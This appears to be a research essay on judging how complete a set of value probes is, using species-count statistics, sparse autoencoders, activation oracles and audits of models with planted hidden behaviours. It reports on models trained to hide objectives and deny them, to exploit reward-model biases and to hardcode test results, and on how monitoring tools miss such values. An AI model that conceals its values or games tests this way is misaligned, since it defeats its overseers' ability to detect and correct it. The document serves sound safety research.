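A dangerous value may be active very rarely. Suppose a model is disposed to sabotage its work in one conversation in a million, and each conversation has 1,000 tokens. If the disposition is active on ten tokens in such a conversation, it is active on ten tokens in a billion overall. If the rule for cities and chemical elements also holds for dispositions, a dictionary would need about 100 million active entries to include this one, eight times as many as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. A somewhat smaller dictionary could capture a disposition that is very strong when active, since the training loss depends on the size of the error as well as its frequency. But the loss doesn't depend on how much harm a feature could do, so a dictionary tends to capture rare dispositions last, even dangerous ones.

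One response is to train the dictionary on different texts. If the same disposition appears in one in a hundred conversations where the model works unsupervised, it is active on one token in 10,000 there. A dictionary trained only on conversations of that kind would need about 10,000 active entries to include it.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a method for this. They take a few example texts from a domain, retrieve similar texts from a large corpus and continue training an existing dictionary on them. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. The resulting dictionary had entries for more of the rare physics terms than one trained further on general text. They also tested the method on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Dictionaries built from five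 example biographies helped to remove the classifier's reliance on gender, which raised its accuracy on the worst-classified group by 12.5 percent.

They also changed the loss to give more weight to the texts that the dictionary rebuilds worst. In place of the average loss L, they minimise

(1/t) × log(average of e^(tL))

If four texts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. With t = 1 the new loss is about 3.7, and as t grows it approaches 5, the largest of the four. This makes training more likely to add an entry for the rare case. The entries also become less specific, but this matters little if the researcher only needs a hint of what to probe next.

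The texts used to search for value directions should include the model's own transcripts. Muhamed and colleagues retrieved theirs from general web text, where a disposition that affects the model only when it acts might never be active. The planted objectives that Wu and Che studied appeared in the models' answers, and Wu and Che trained their second dictionary on those answers.

The researcher still has to choose the domain, but this is easier than listing values, because a domain such as "unsupervised work on a company's servers" covers sabotage, theft of files and many things nobody has thought of. But a specialised dictionary will also miss a disposition that appears only when a model helps to train its successor, if the researcher has no transcripts of such work.

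## Estimating how many value concepts remain unfound

How often a search has found each value concept gives some information about how many it has missed. If many concepts have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. If every concept has turned up ten times, the list is probably close to complete, at least for the situations the researcher sampled.

Estimating how many value concepts remain unfound is a version of what statisticians call the species problem. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely observed species to learn about the species not yet observed. The same problem arises in estimating how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. No published work appears to have applied the estimators developed for this problem to value probes or language model features. Using them to judge a probe set is therefore a proposal,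 and the evidence about how well they work comes from other applications.

### The chance that the next concept is new

Suppose a researcher draws 400 choices at random from an agent's transcripts and labels each with the one value concept that best explains it. The labels contain 120 distinct concepts, of which 30 appear once and 15 appear twice.

The *unseen mass* is the probability that the next draw will show a concept not yet on the list. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out an estimate of it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014) recount in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*. With n draws and f₁ concepts seen exactly once, it is

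unseen mass ≈ f₁/n = 30/400 = 7.5 percent

Exactly 30 of the 400 draws show a concept that appears in no other draw. A draw set aside at random therefore has a 30 in 400 chance of showing a concept missing from the other 399. The next draw should have about the same chance of showing a new concept, which is why the estimate works.

The estimate assumes that the draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) bounds the estimate's bias at 2/(n + 1) for n draws, or half a percentage point for 400. Chance variation adds a larger uncertainty, of about 4 points either way.

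Transcripts can easily break the independence assumption. One long conversation about a whistleblower might supply 20 draws that all show loyalty, so taking one choice from each conversation is safer. The distribution also changes whenever the developer updates the model or a new group of users arrives.

The researcher also needs the raw counts, including those for the rarest concepts. Anthropic's catalogue of 3,307 values from Claude's conversations wouldn't work, because its privacy filter removed the rarest ones. Without them, f₁ would be close to zero and the catalogue would look complete.

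Most conversations show more than one value. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that f₁/n is then a good estimate of the expected number of new concepts in the next conversation, which can be greater than 1. The paper's bound on the error is looser when each conversation shows more concepts. With three per conversation on average, the typical error is at most about 0.12 new concepts for 400 conversations and 0.025 for 10,000. The bound is therefore of little use for an estimate of 0.075 unless the estimate is based on thousands of conversations.

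### A lower bound on the total

The unseen mass doesn't tell us how many concepts are missing, since 7.5 percent of the draws could come from ten concepts or ten thousand. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on the total. If S is the number of concepts seen and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the bound is

total ≥ S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 120 + 900/30 = 150

To derive the bound, suppose concept i appears λ_i times on average in a sample of this size, and its count follows a Poisson distribution. The chances of seeing it zero times, once and twice are then e^(−λ_i), λ_i e^(−λ_i) and λ_i² e^(−λ_i)/2. Summing each chance over all concepts gives the expected values of f₀ (the number unseen), f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so the expected f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂).

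The two sides are equal only if all concepts are equally common. Otherwise the formula underestimates the number of unseen concepts. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to musical repertoires, points out that coverage calculated from a lower bound on the total is an upper bound. If the researcher has working probes for all 120 concepts, list coverage is therefore at most about 80 percent. The lower bound is itself uncertain, with a standard 95 percent interval from about 132 to 194 concepts.

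The true total could be far higher. Suppose the agent had another thousand value concepts, each explaining one choice in ten million. There would be a 96 percent chance that none of them appeared in 400 draws, in which case the bound would still be 150 even though the total was over 1,100.

It is easier to predict how many new concepts a small additional sample would find. For a further t × n draws, the prediction is tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − …, where f₃ is the number of concepts seen three times. Another 40 draws (t = 0.1) should find about three new concepts. But Favaro and colleagues explain that the formula becomes unstable once the additional sample is larger than the original, because the powers of t then grow quickly. With t = 100, the first two terms are 3,000 and −150,000.

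### Comparing two lists

A researcher with two lists can use their overlap instead. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. For lists of n₁ and n₂ concepts that share m, the estimate is

total ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose one list has 100 concepts and the other 80, and they share 40. The first list contains half of the second. If the second is a fair sample of all the concepts, the first contains about half of all the concepts too, so there are about 200 in total. The two lists together contain 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 of them, so about 60 remain unfound.

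If the lists share nothing, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives 199 for the same lists. But it can produce a reassuring number from almost no evidence. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one reviewer found no defects and another found 12. The estimate is 12, as if the second reviewer had found every defect, although the first reviewer's empty list gives no information about how many the second missed.

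The method assumes that the lists are independent and that each concept is equally likely to appear on a list. Lists of values rarely meet either condition. People with a similar education tend to think of the same values, and language models favour the same familiar ones.

Suppose there are 500 concepts, but only 200 have familiar names, and both authors draw only on those. Lists of 100 and 80 will then share about 40, and the estimate will be 200. The researcher will believe the lists cover 70 percent of the concepts when they cover 28 percent.

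The error is larger if the same language model writes both lists. They might share 76 concepts, which gives an estimated total of 105. The lists contain 104 distinct concepts between them, so they seem to cover 99 percent of the total. If whoever writes the second list looks at the first and tries not to repeat it, the estimate will be too high. With only ten shared concepts, it would be 800.

A third list from a different kind of source can expose the problem. If a researcher finds 50 concepts by searching the part of the agent's activations that the probes don't capture, and only 14 of them are among the 140 already known, treating the 140 as one list gives an estimated total of 140 × 50/14 = 500. An estimate this far from the original 200 shows that at least one pair of lists isn't independent. The higher estimate is usually more credible, because similar authors and unequal familiarity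 both push the estimate down.

### Trials on language models and software

The closest trial on language models counted knowledge instead of values. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems and human diseases nine models could name. For theorems, they sent each model the same request for 20 theorems 30,000 times and checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 distinct theorems and ChatGPT-4o named 702. But a larger share of ChatGPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely in its answers, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for ChatGPT-3.5.

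To test the method, Li and colleagues hid between half and three quarters of the responses and predicted how many new theorems the hidden responses contained. The predictions closely matched the true numbers. These tests extrapolated to at most three times the size of the observed sample, while the published totals come from extrapolating to 100 times its size. They used a smoothed formula that gives less weight to the unstable later terms, but no test shows that it is accurate at 100 times the sample size.

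Some of the totals are hard to believe as measures of knowledge. The estimate was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Claude could probably state far more theorems than it listed, but it kept repeating the same famous ones, as Li and colleagues observed in all the models. Clearer instructions raised the estimates, as did asking for more theorems at a time. The method therefore estimates how many theorems a model would eventually list in response to a given prompt.

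Similarly, an estimate from an agent's transcripts covers only the values that the researcher's labelling method would eventually find in such transcripts, so it leaves out any value the model conceals.

Software testers have more experience with these estimators. In fuzzing, they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and record which parts of its code the inputs reach. Each part counts as a species, and the testers want to know how many parts are reachable in total. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) describe a plan to test 12 estimators but report no results yet. They will generate 100 large programs whose reachable code they know, and check how often the estimators' 90 percent confidence intervals contain the true number.

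They also plan a check that works when the true number is unknown. Testers usually group inputs into fixed periods, such as 15 minutes, and count how many periods reach each part of the code. The period is arbitrary, so changing it to 60 minutes shouldn't change the estimate much. Liyanage and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues in which estimators failed a similar check. Their estimates of how many deliberately inserted faults a set of tests could ever detect depended on how the researchers grouped the tests.

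Researchers can run the same check on value concepts with very little extra work. They can count the conversations in which each concept appears, then count users or days instead, and estimate the total number of concepts from each set of counts. If the estimate is 150 by conversation and 300 by user, neither is very reliable.

Liyanage and colleagues also report that deciding when to stop is easier than estimating the total. Earlier work found that testers can reliably stop once the number of parts reached in exactly two periods equals or exceeds the number reached in exactly one. In the example with 400 draws, 30 concepts appear once and 15 appear twice, so by this rule the researcher should continue.

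### Dictionaries as repeated captures

Sparse autoencoders are another source of lists. Their training starts from random numbers, so a researcher can train several dictionaries on the same activations with different random seeds and treat each dictionary as a separate list.

Dictionaries trained separately on the same data differ a good deal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia 160M. They paired the entries and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42 percent of the entries were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

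Paulo and Belrose didn't estimate a total, but their figures can be used in the formula for two lists. For Pythia, it gives 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features. Their larger experiment shows that this is wrong as a count of matched entries. They trained nine dictionaries, and on average about 35 percent of the entries in each had no match in any of the other eight. If every dictionary were a random 42 percent of the same 78,000 features, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent, of its entries would have no match. The entries found in only one dictionary also number about 9 × 0.35 × 32,768 = 103,000, which is more than the estimated total.

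Some features are easier to find than others, which explains part of the discrepancy. Entries that were active least often were the least likely to be shared. When all dictionaries find the same common features, they overlap more than independent samples would, and the estimated total is too low.

But the 103,000 unmatched entries may not each be a separate feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared. About 52 percent of the entries were stable, with a match in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 percent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent.

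The unstable entries mostly responded to surface features of the text, such as fragments of words. Switching off many of them hardly changed the model's predictions, while switching off a quarter as many stable entries harmed them much more. The individual unstable entries didn't reappear in other dictionaries, but the subspaces they spanned did, since the main directions among one dictionary's unstable entries also described those of another well. Different seeds therefore seem to divide up the same region of activation space in different ways.

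Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Nearly every dictionary recovered the 80. An entry for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other dictionaries, and these entries matched the true features poorly. A researcher could use these dictionaries to locate the plane and cover it with two probes, but couldn't tell from the entries that it held 20 features, so list coverage would still be unknown.

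The proportion of stable entries also depends heavily on how the dictionaries are trained. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, late 2026) compared dictionaries trained from three random seeds on Pythia-70m and counted an entry as stable if both other dictionaries had a match for it. With 64 active entries allowed per token, 64 percent of entries were stable. With 128, 56 percent were stable, and with 256, 3 percent were. Most entries were never active with 256, but even among the active ones only about 16 percent were stable. The model was the same each time, so a total estimated from these overlaps would mostly reflect the training settings.

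All three dictionaries also processed the training texts in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes their entries easier to match. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text are more independent. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five collections of text and found that pairs shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features.

More careful training can make dictionaries agree more closely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features of different dictionaries on language model activations. They argue that pessimism about unstable features is premature.

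Dictionaries can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data with known features. None recovered the full set, and their entries typically had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature. Yet every run reached the same kind of wrong solution and reconstructed the data almost perfectly. If dictionaries all make the same mistake, comparing them underestimates how much is missing, just as comparing two lists by similar authors does.

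### What counts as one concept

All these estimates assume that the researcher can tell whether two finds are the same. This is usually easy for animals, but value concepts have no agreed boundaries. Candour might be a form of honesty or a separate concept, and the choice changes every number in the calculation.

In the example with 400 draws, suppose the researcher decides that 20 of the 30 concepts seen once are only variants of common ones and merges them. Or suppose 20 common concepts each include one unusual case, and the researcher gives each unusual case its own label.

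| Labelling | Distinct concepts | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen mass | Lower bound on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 30 | 15 | 7.5% | 150 |
| 20 rare concepts merged into common ones | 100 | 10 | 15 | 2.5% | 103 |
| 20 unusual cases split off | 140 | 50 | 15 | 12.5% | 223 |

The draws are identical in all three rows. Rare concepts affect the estimates most, and they are also the hardest to classify because the researcher has seen so few examples. Changes can be much larger in real catalogues, as when Anthropic merged its 3,307 values into 339.

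Li and colleagues limited their method to things that are easy to count, such as named theorems. They note that it would be hard to apply to proof techniques, because a single proof can combine several and they are difficult to identify automatically. Values are more like proof techniques in this respect.

Researchers who count directions in activation space still have to choose how similar two directions must be to count as one. If the limit is a cosine of 0.7, a plane has room for at most seven different directions. A limit of 0.9 allows 13, and 0.99 allows 44. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) used a limit of 0.7 for dictionaries on GPT-2 and 0.4 for those on a Gemma model, based on how the entries behaved in each.

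The same paper shows that some entries in a larger dictionary combine several entries of a smaller one. For example, an entry for "Einstein" could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Combining can also inflate the count. Three colours and three shapes are six features, but a dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", can use fewer active entries per image. Similarly, a dictionary might have separate entries for lying out of loyalty and lying out of fear, where a researcher would list lying, loyalty and fear.

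Peng and colleagues are more optimistic that there is a right count. In their theory, splitting is temporary. A medium-sized dictionary may replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, but a large enough dictionary should contain both. They tested this on three hierarchies, including the classification of species. At every level, one of the two largest dictionaries, with 65,536 or 131,072 entries, recovered the most features. Some broad features became harder to find as the dictionaries grew, then reappeared in larger ones. However, these tests used models that turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search, and nobody has shown that an AI assistant's values form such clear hierarchies.

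It makes sense to choose a rule for when two value concepts count as one, based on the purpose of the count. A researcher who wants to know how many probes are missing could treat two concepts as one if a probe for either detects the other almost as well as a dedicated probe would. By this rule, candour and honesty are one concept for a model if one probe is enough for both. The researcher should fix the rule before counting, then repeat the calculation with a stricter and a looser rule and report all three totals.

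### Common concepts and harmful ones

Unseen mass weights concepts by how often they appear, regardless of how much harm they could do. Suppose a researcher continues to 40,000 draws and only eight concepts have appeared exactly once. The estimated unseen mass is then 0.02 percent. If the model makes a million such choices a day, about 200 of them would involve a concept that isn't on the list. Those choices could all be harmless matters of style, or they could include a few attempts to copy confidential files.

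As with tests of behavioural coverage, a partial remedy is to sample high-stakes situations separately. The estimate then applies only to those situations.

The researcher can also use the same reasoning to estimate the expected harm from unlisted concepts in the next draw, by adding up the harm of the draws whose concepts appear only once and dividing by n. If 29 of the 30 such draws in the original example have a harm of 1 and the other has a harm of 1,000, the estimate is 1,029/400, or about 2.6 per draw. Without the draw that has a harm of 1,000, the estimate would have been about 0.07, so a single draw can change the result by a factor of more than 30.

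## Testing the probe set on values known to be present

Nobody can check an estimate of how many values remain unfound in a real model, because the true number is unknown. But researchers can make a test model in which they know some of the values. One team trains values into the model, and a second team, which isn't told what they are, looks for them with the probe set. The share of planted values that the second team detects is the probe set's recall.

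### Running the test

Recall is evidence about coverage only if the planted values are a representative sample of the values that matter. If the first team picks them from the list used to build the probes, the test shows whether the probes work, but the list could still be missing many values. Concepts the researcher held out when building the list are a better source, and values chosen by people who have never seen the list are better still.

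The second team should choose its probes, texts and detection threshold before it gets any models. Some of the models should be clean, with nothing planted in them. Suppose the set has 40 probes, and each gives a false alarm on 2 percent of clean models. If the false alarms are independent, at least one probe reacts to 55 percent of the clean models. A team that counts any reaction as a detection would therefore seem to find more than half of the planted values by chance. The team can correct for this as the completeness score corrects for guessing. If the set flags 70 percent of the planted models and 30 percent of the clean ones, its recall is about (0.70 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 57 percent.

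Every planted value takes a separate training run, so samples tend to be small. If the set detects 14 of 20 planted values and gives no false alarms, its recall is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 48 to 85 percent. This comes from Wilson's formula, where p is the measured share, n is the number of planted values and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

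A probe set that detects all 20 planted values may still miss others. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of detecting all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰, which stays above 5 percent until m reaches about 14 percent. To lower that 14 percent limit to 5 percent, the set would have to detect 59 planted values without a miss, and to lower it to 1 percent, 299. Wu and Che's atlas revealed all three of the objectives they planted, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 percent.

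The probe set may miss a value because it has no suitable probe for it, or because none of the texts activated the value. The team can distinguish these cases by repeating the test on texts that are known to trigger the planted behaviour. If the set then detects four of the six values it missed, the original texts failed to activate those four, and the set has no suitable probe for the other two.

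### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models built for tests of this kind. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and there are four versions for each behaviour. Many lists of values would cover flattery or deferring to users who are wrong, but few would cover a growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. Some behaviours also appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

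Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by also using confessions as examples to avoid.

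An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The agent then received one extra tool at a time. Five of these tools, including sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering, were white-box, meaning that they read or change activations.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of white-box tools on success |
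|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive replies | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive replies | Roughly none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Confessions as bad examples too | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions as bad examples too | Down 3.8 points |

The most successful tools had a second language model write many varied prompts for the model under test, without using activations. These tools raised overall success to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. But on the hardest models, in the last row of the table, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

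None of the tools was a fixed set of value probes, so the study doesn't provide a recall figure for one. Because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, researchers can test their own probe sets on them. They should count behaviours rather than versions, because the four versions of one behaviour aren't independent. If a set detects all four versions of ten behaviours and none of the others, counting versions gives 40 out of 56, with an interval from 59 to 82 percent. Counting behaviours gives 10 out of 14, with a more realistic interval from 45 to 88 percent.

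The experiments also show that a correct signal doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a sparse autoencoder and in 8 of 16 with one. For models that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A test of a probe set should therefore record how often the right probe reacts and, separately, how often the person reading the output identifies the value.

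### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues organised an audit in which teams searched a test model for a single hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of that model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version was first trained on documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had been taught that reward models score such recipes higher.

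Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. All four examined the same objective, so the result is evidence about teams, and it has a sample size of one as a test of how many kinds of value an audit can find.

Later experiments replaced the teams with automated auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the test model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that didn't include the invented paper. With an autoencoder trained on general text, the researchers' own auditors found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. A probe set could likewise detect several odd preferences and miss the motive that connects them.

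### Asking open questions about activations

Instead of fixing the concepts in advance, a researcher can train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The question comes with placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the method adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

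h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples, in which they answered questions about instructions given to the assistant, classified texts and predicted neighbouring words. Karvonen and colleagues then tested them on fine-tuned models that concealed information. The oracles had received no activations from fine-tuned models during training. In one test, each of 20 versions of Gemma gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed encoded instructions and hid them, the oracle succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier white-box method.

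These oracles' guesses are often wrong and rarely marked as guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle to explain a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it fabricated an explanation about memorable brand names. The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether a model secretly favours its developer, an oracle may answer yes because that is plausible, so the researcher should ask the same question about clean models.

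Natural language autoencoders avoid the leading question. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for keeping the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders for Claude models explained between 60 and 80 percent of the variance, so the descriptions omit at least a fifth of it, and a value could be in the omitted part, as with a dictionary.

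Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried this method on the model that exploited reward models (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic, 2026). Without access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 percent of runs with the new tool and in under 3 percent without it. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described only individual biases.

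The descriptions also contain invented details. For a prompt about a rabbit poem, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur on neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about the model's motives in the same way.

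*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the training doesn't require a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation. In the earlier example with three features in a plane, pure flattery had the same activation as dishonesty combined with disobedience. Either description would allow a perfect reconstruction, so a perfect score wouldn't show which was right.

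More training doesn't necessarily help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions predicted behaviour better as training continued, but also included more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that adding a short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the claims more accurate, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. It also found that some auditing scores fell during long training even as reconstruction improved, perhaps because the details an auditor needs aren't the ones that help reconstruction most.

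Like sparse autoencoders, these tools are therefore better for suggesting concepts that the list lacks than for replacing probes.

### Measuring what fine-tuning changes

A second kind of test uses real training. The researcher runs a model before and after fine-tuning on the same texts and subtracts the activations. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, average these differences over the tokens of each prompt and then over all prompts. If the result is Δ and P projects onto the probed span, the share of the shift inside the span is

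‖PΔ‖² ÷ ‖Δ‖²

Most of Δ may have nothing to do with values, which can make a useful probe set look almost useless. Suppose harmful fine-tuning shifts the average activation by (2, 9, 1), where the first number lies along a probed direction for cruelty, the second reflects a change in writing style and the third lies along an unprobed direction. The probed share of the squared length is 4/86, or about 5 percent. If fine-tuning on harmless texts in the same style shifts the average by (0, 9, 0), subtracting that shift leaves (2, 0, 1), and the probed share rises to 4/5, or 80 percent.

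Dictionary features also need a comparison. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, between 7 and 27 percent of features shifted under harmful or harmless fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift.

Averaging can also cancel out changes that differ between texts. If fine-tuning shifts one text by (3, 4) and another by (3, −4), the average is (3, 0). A probe along the first axis captures all of the average but only 36 percent of the two shifts' total squared length. The researcher should also compute the share from the individual shifts.

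Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied the geometry of such changes. They fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, h_after ≈ W·h_before + b, so the shift is about (W − I)h_before + b, where I is the identity matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to split W − I into orthogonal directions, ordered by size. This gives the effective dimension of the change, calculated as for the role vectors of Lu and colleagues but with squared sizes in place of variances. (A shift that is the same for every text can end up in b, which this count ignores.)

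They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to refuse jailbreaks. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and smaller ones responded to things like hypothetical framing and role-play. An ordinary refusal probe was nearly at right angles to each direction they compared it with, which suggests that it blends several of them. If a shift is spread evenly over four such directions, a probe that blends them equally has a cosine of 0.5 with each but captures a quarter of the shift.

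The shift test can detect only what training changed. If a model already had a value and fine-tuning didn't change it, the value doesn't contribute to Δ.

### Harmful shifts along known directions

The best evidence that a small probe set can be enough comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful fine-tuning can cause. Several studies found that this fine-tuning shifts the model along character-trait directions that researchers could have extracted beforehand. If each harmful dataset instead moved the model in its own direction, no short list of probes could cover all the shifts.

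These directions are called persona vectors. Beckmann and Butlin describe 2025 work that used them to predict and control the changes in character caused by narrow fine-tuning. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training examples that moved Qwen2.5-14B further along an "evil" direction also led to stronger evil behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a small subspace before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same replies twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations came from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The share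 of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers.

Three models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also shifted in nearly the same direction. Their agreement score was 0.90, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.11 for random changes. A few character probes might therefore detect harmful training in areas nobody had thought to list.

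There are several reasons not to rely on this. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, and removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. When Nadaf removed the subspace after harmful training was complete, only 36 percent of the misalignment disappeared, so much of the finished behaviour didn't depend on the subspace, even though it was necessary for the disposition to form.

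The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code. With low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change, the model gave misaligned answers to 3.4 percent of unrelated questions, and its activations could move towards the misaligned persona, with a cosine as high as +0.17. With full fine-tuning on the same data, 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned and the activations moved slightly away from the persona, with a cosine of −0.10. On another set of texts, both models' activations moved away from the persona, more so with full fine-tuning. Judged by a persona probe, the second model would therefore have seemed to improve, although it too had learned to write insecure code.

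Even a cosine of 0.17 means that only 3 percent of the shift's squared length lies along the persona direction. That is far more than chance would give in thousands of dimensions, but a direction's share of the shift doesn't measure its share of the behaviour. Cao and colleagues took the average shift from fine-tuning on insecure code, tripled it, and added it to the original model. This alone made the model comply with many harmful requests. A researcher could build a better test of the probe set on this result by adding the probed part, PΔ, and the remainder, Δ − PΔ, separately. If only the probed part produces the bad behaviour, the set covers what matters in this shift, even if PΔ is small.

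The measured shift also depends on which model's activations are used. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) runs a fine-tuned model's replies and the original model's replies through the original model. It calculates the shift as the difference between them along a trait direction, divided by the standard deviation of the original replies. One fine-tuned model shifted by +2.4 standard deviations on "impolite" and +1.5 on "evil". But this method can detect only changes visible in the replies. For another model, the shift along the Assistant Axis was −0.06 when the original model processed the replies and −0.63 when the fine-tuned model did, so a monitor that used only the original model would have missed most of the change.

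### Are planted values like natural ones?

Planted values may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, while a value that emerges from ordinary training might be more spread out. The method of planting also made a large difference in their results. The average success rate on the same 14 behaviours was 51.3 percent in the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent in the hardest.

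One remedy is to mix ordinary conversations into the training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained their secret-word models on data that was 90 percent ordinary chat, so that the secret would leave a less obvious trace. But when they mixed an equal amount of ordinary chat into the harmful-advice data for other models, the broader misalignment almost disappeared. A more realistic training mix may therefore remove the value the test was supposed to contain.

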